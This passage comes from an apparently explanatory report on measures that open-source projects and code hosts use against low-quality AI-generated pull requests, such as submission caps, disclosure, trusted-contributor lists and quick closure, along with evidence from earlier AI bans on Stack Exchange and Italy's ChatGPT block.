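Projects and hosts have other ways to reduce bad submissions, many of which don't depend on knowing who used a model. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a study of 67 projects, also treats how to govern AI contributions as a wider question than whether to ban them.

| Measure | What it targets | Main cost | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage and build limits | Waste of a host's resources | Busy, useful projects need exceptions | Poor code that uses few resources |
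| Cap on open pull requests | Many submissions from one person | Slows productive outsiders | Huge changes, and single ones from many people |
| Disclosure | Hidden AI use | Extra work for honest contributors | Lies |
| Proof of understanding | Authors who can't explain their code | Reviewers' time | Answers written by a model |
| Trusted-contributor list | Unknown contributors | Loses good newcomers | Careless work by trusted people |
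| Quick closure | Obvious faults | Mistaken rejections | Plausible but poor code |

**Storage and build limits** suit a code host best, for the reasons given earlier. A published limit in gigabytes and build minutes would be easier to follow than Codeberg's informal guideline on resource use, and staff could raise it for projects with many users. It wouldn't help reviewers or improve the stored code.

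**Caps on open pull requests** stop one person from filling the queue. GitHub now offers them as a setting, which it explains in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. A project chooses how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once. Pull requests opened by the person's agents count towards the limit, drafts don't, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Contributors then have to decide which of their changes matter most before anyone reviews them.

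A cap on submissions per person helps only if the bad ones come from people who send many. The Python library Click received 291 marked pull requests from 256 people, so even a lifetime limit of one per person would have stopped only 35 of them. Only a limit on size would have stopped Drupal's two enormous changes.

Disclosure doesn't keep out any code by itself, but it helps reviewers see where to look more closely. Projects don't agree on how contributors should disclose AI use. In the policies Hora and colleagues studied, pull request descriptions make up 64.7% of the places named for disclosure, and commit messages make up 26.7%. Some projects require a trailer that others forbid. A host could offer a standard disclosure field and let each project decide how to use the answer.

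Requiring contributors to show that they understand their code comes closest to what reviewers say they want. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people from 31 countries who had experience reviewing code. Respondents generally didn't treat AI authorship alone as a reason to reject a change. They wanted a limited scope, reasons that fit the project, evidence beyond a passing automated build, an author who responds, and someone to maintain the code after it is merged. The survey doesn't show how these reviewers behave when they have many changes waiting.

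Asking for explanations takes up reviewers' time, and contributors can pass the questions to a model, as Zig's team found. It is easier to check whether a person is there at all. The testing tool Vitest labels submissions that seem fully automated as "maybe automated" and closes them after three days unless a real person responds. This filters out agents that nobody is watching and takes maintainers almost no time, though it doesn't establish that the author understands the code.

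**Trusted-contributor lists** use a person's record as the marker. There is some reason to think this works better than AI use. Afroz and colleagues studied 294 projects, and the strongest effect they found was a lower merge rate for one-time contributors. But the comparison is partly circular, since some people contribute only once because a maintainer rejected their first change.

Such lists would also exclude many people to keep out a small amount of code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues cite an older study by Pinto and colleagues in which casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote only 1.7% of the commits. A project that turned them away would lose very little code now, but it might also lose the few who would have become regulars. Combining two markers excludes fewer people. The project behind the Python tool Mypy, for example, closes mostly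 AI-generated changes with little human input only if they come from new contributors.

Hora and colleagues found 188 countermeasures against AI slop in the policies they read. The most common, with 91, was closing pull requests with little or no review. Another 39 involved banning or blocking users, 26 forbade fully autonomous agents, and only three capped the number of pull requests. Closing a bad pull request takes a maintainer very little effort, and the data-processing system Apache Flink lists signs that a reviewer can check in the pull request itself, such as tests that don't exercise the change and long descriptions that nobody has edited.

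The mistakes harm contributors. In another study cited by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, about 30% of people whose pull requests were not accepted said the experience discouraged them. A project can reduce this harm by giving a one-line reason and letting the contributor reopen the pull request with improvements.

**Controls from the host** make several of these measures easier to use. Since February 2026, GitHub projects have been able to turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, according to GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026). Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues* (2026) reports that GitHub added the pull request caps in June, along with a way to stop outsiders from opening issues, which are reports of problems or requests for changes. In August, GitHub's *Set pull request limits at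 the organization level* (2026) announced that an organization could set one cap for all its projects.

None of these settings requires GitHub to decide whether AI-assisted code is good. A project that welcomes agents can leave them all off, and one like Zig can turn them all on. They don't yet deal with a person who sends one change to each of several hundred projects. Only the host can see that pattern, so the host should be the one to limit it. GitHub says it is looking into limits that work across projects.

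### What happened after earlier bans

No published study compares code quality at a host or catalogue before and after a ban on AI assistance. The bans at Codeberg and SourceHut are only a few months old, and GNOME, whose ban is older, has published no counts. GNOME's queue was reportedly still full of generated extensions months after the ban, which suggests that many people ignored the rule or didn't know about it. But without earlier figures, nobody can tell whether the ban reduced the number of these extensions.

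The closest evidence on platform bans comes from Stack Exchange, a network of sites where volunteers answer questions. Between the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and April 2023, 18 of its communities banned AI-generated content. Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, used difference-in-differences to compare 15 of them with 85 similar communities without a ban.

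The share of answers that a detector labelled as AI-written fell sharply after the bans but rose slightly in other communities. Some AI answers still got through the bans. The number of questions rose by 13%, perhaps because people expected answers from humans, but the share of questions with an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, from an average of about 16%. In science and technology communities, which are the most similar to programming, neither measure changed reliably.

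This modestly supports the idea that a ban can change what people submit, even when moderators can't detect every violation. But the researchers relied on a detector, so part of the fall may come from people disguising their AI-written answers. The volume and speed of answers are also weak evidence of whether they were right. And the bans date from when models were far weaker, so people may lose more by giving them up now.

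Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared the daily work of more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. During the ban, less experienced users in Italy produced more code and better code for a short time, while experienced users became less productive at routine tasks. If that still held, a ban would improve code quality most among beginners and reduce productivity most among experts. But Italy blocked access to a chatbot rather than forbidding people to submit its code, and findings about the chatbot of early 2023 are weak evidence about the agents of 2026.

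The evidence for narrower measures is no better. Hora and colleagues still plan to test whether the countermeasures they found reduce low-quality contributions. Rahman, Alam and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues in which projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure, richer review discussions, and different results for code quality. The policies may not have caused these differences, because projects that write policies may differ from others in many ways.

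GitHub cites praise from maintainers in support of caps on pull requests. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, wrote that the limits had "helped us want to review pull requests again". That helps tired volunteers, but GitHub chose which comments to publish and gave no figures on review times or merge rates. It could produce those figures fairly easily, since it knows which projects turned on the caps and when.
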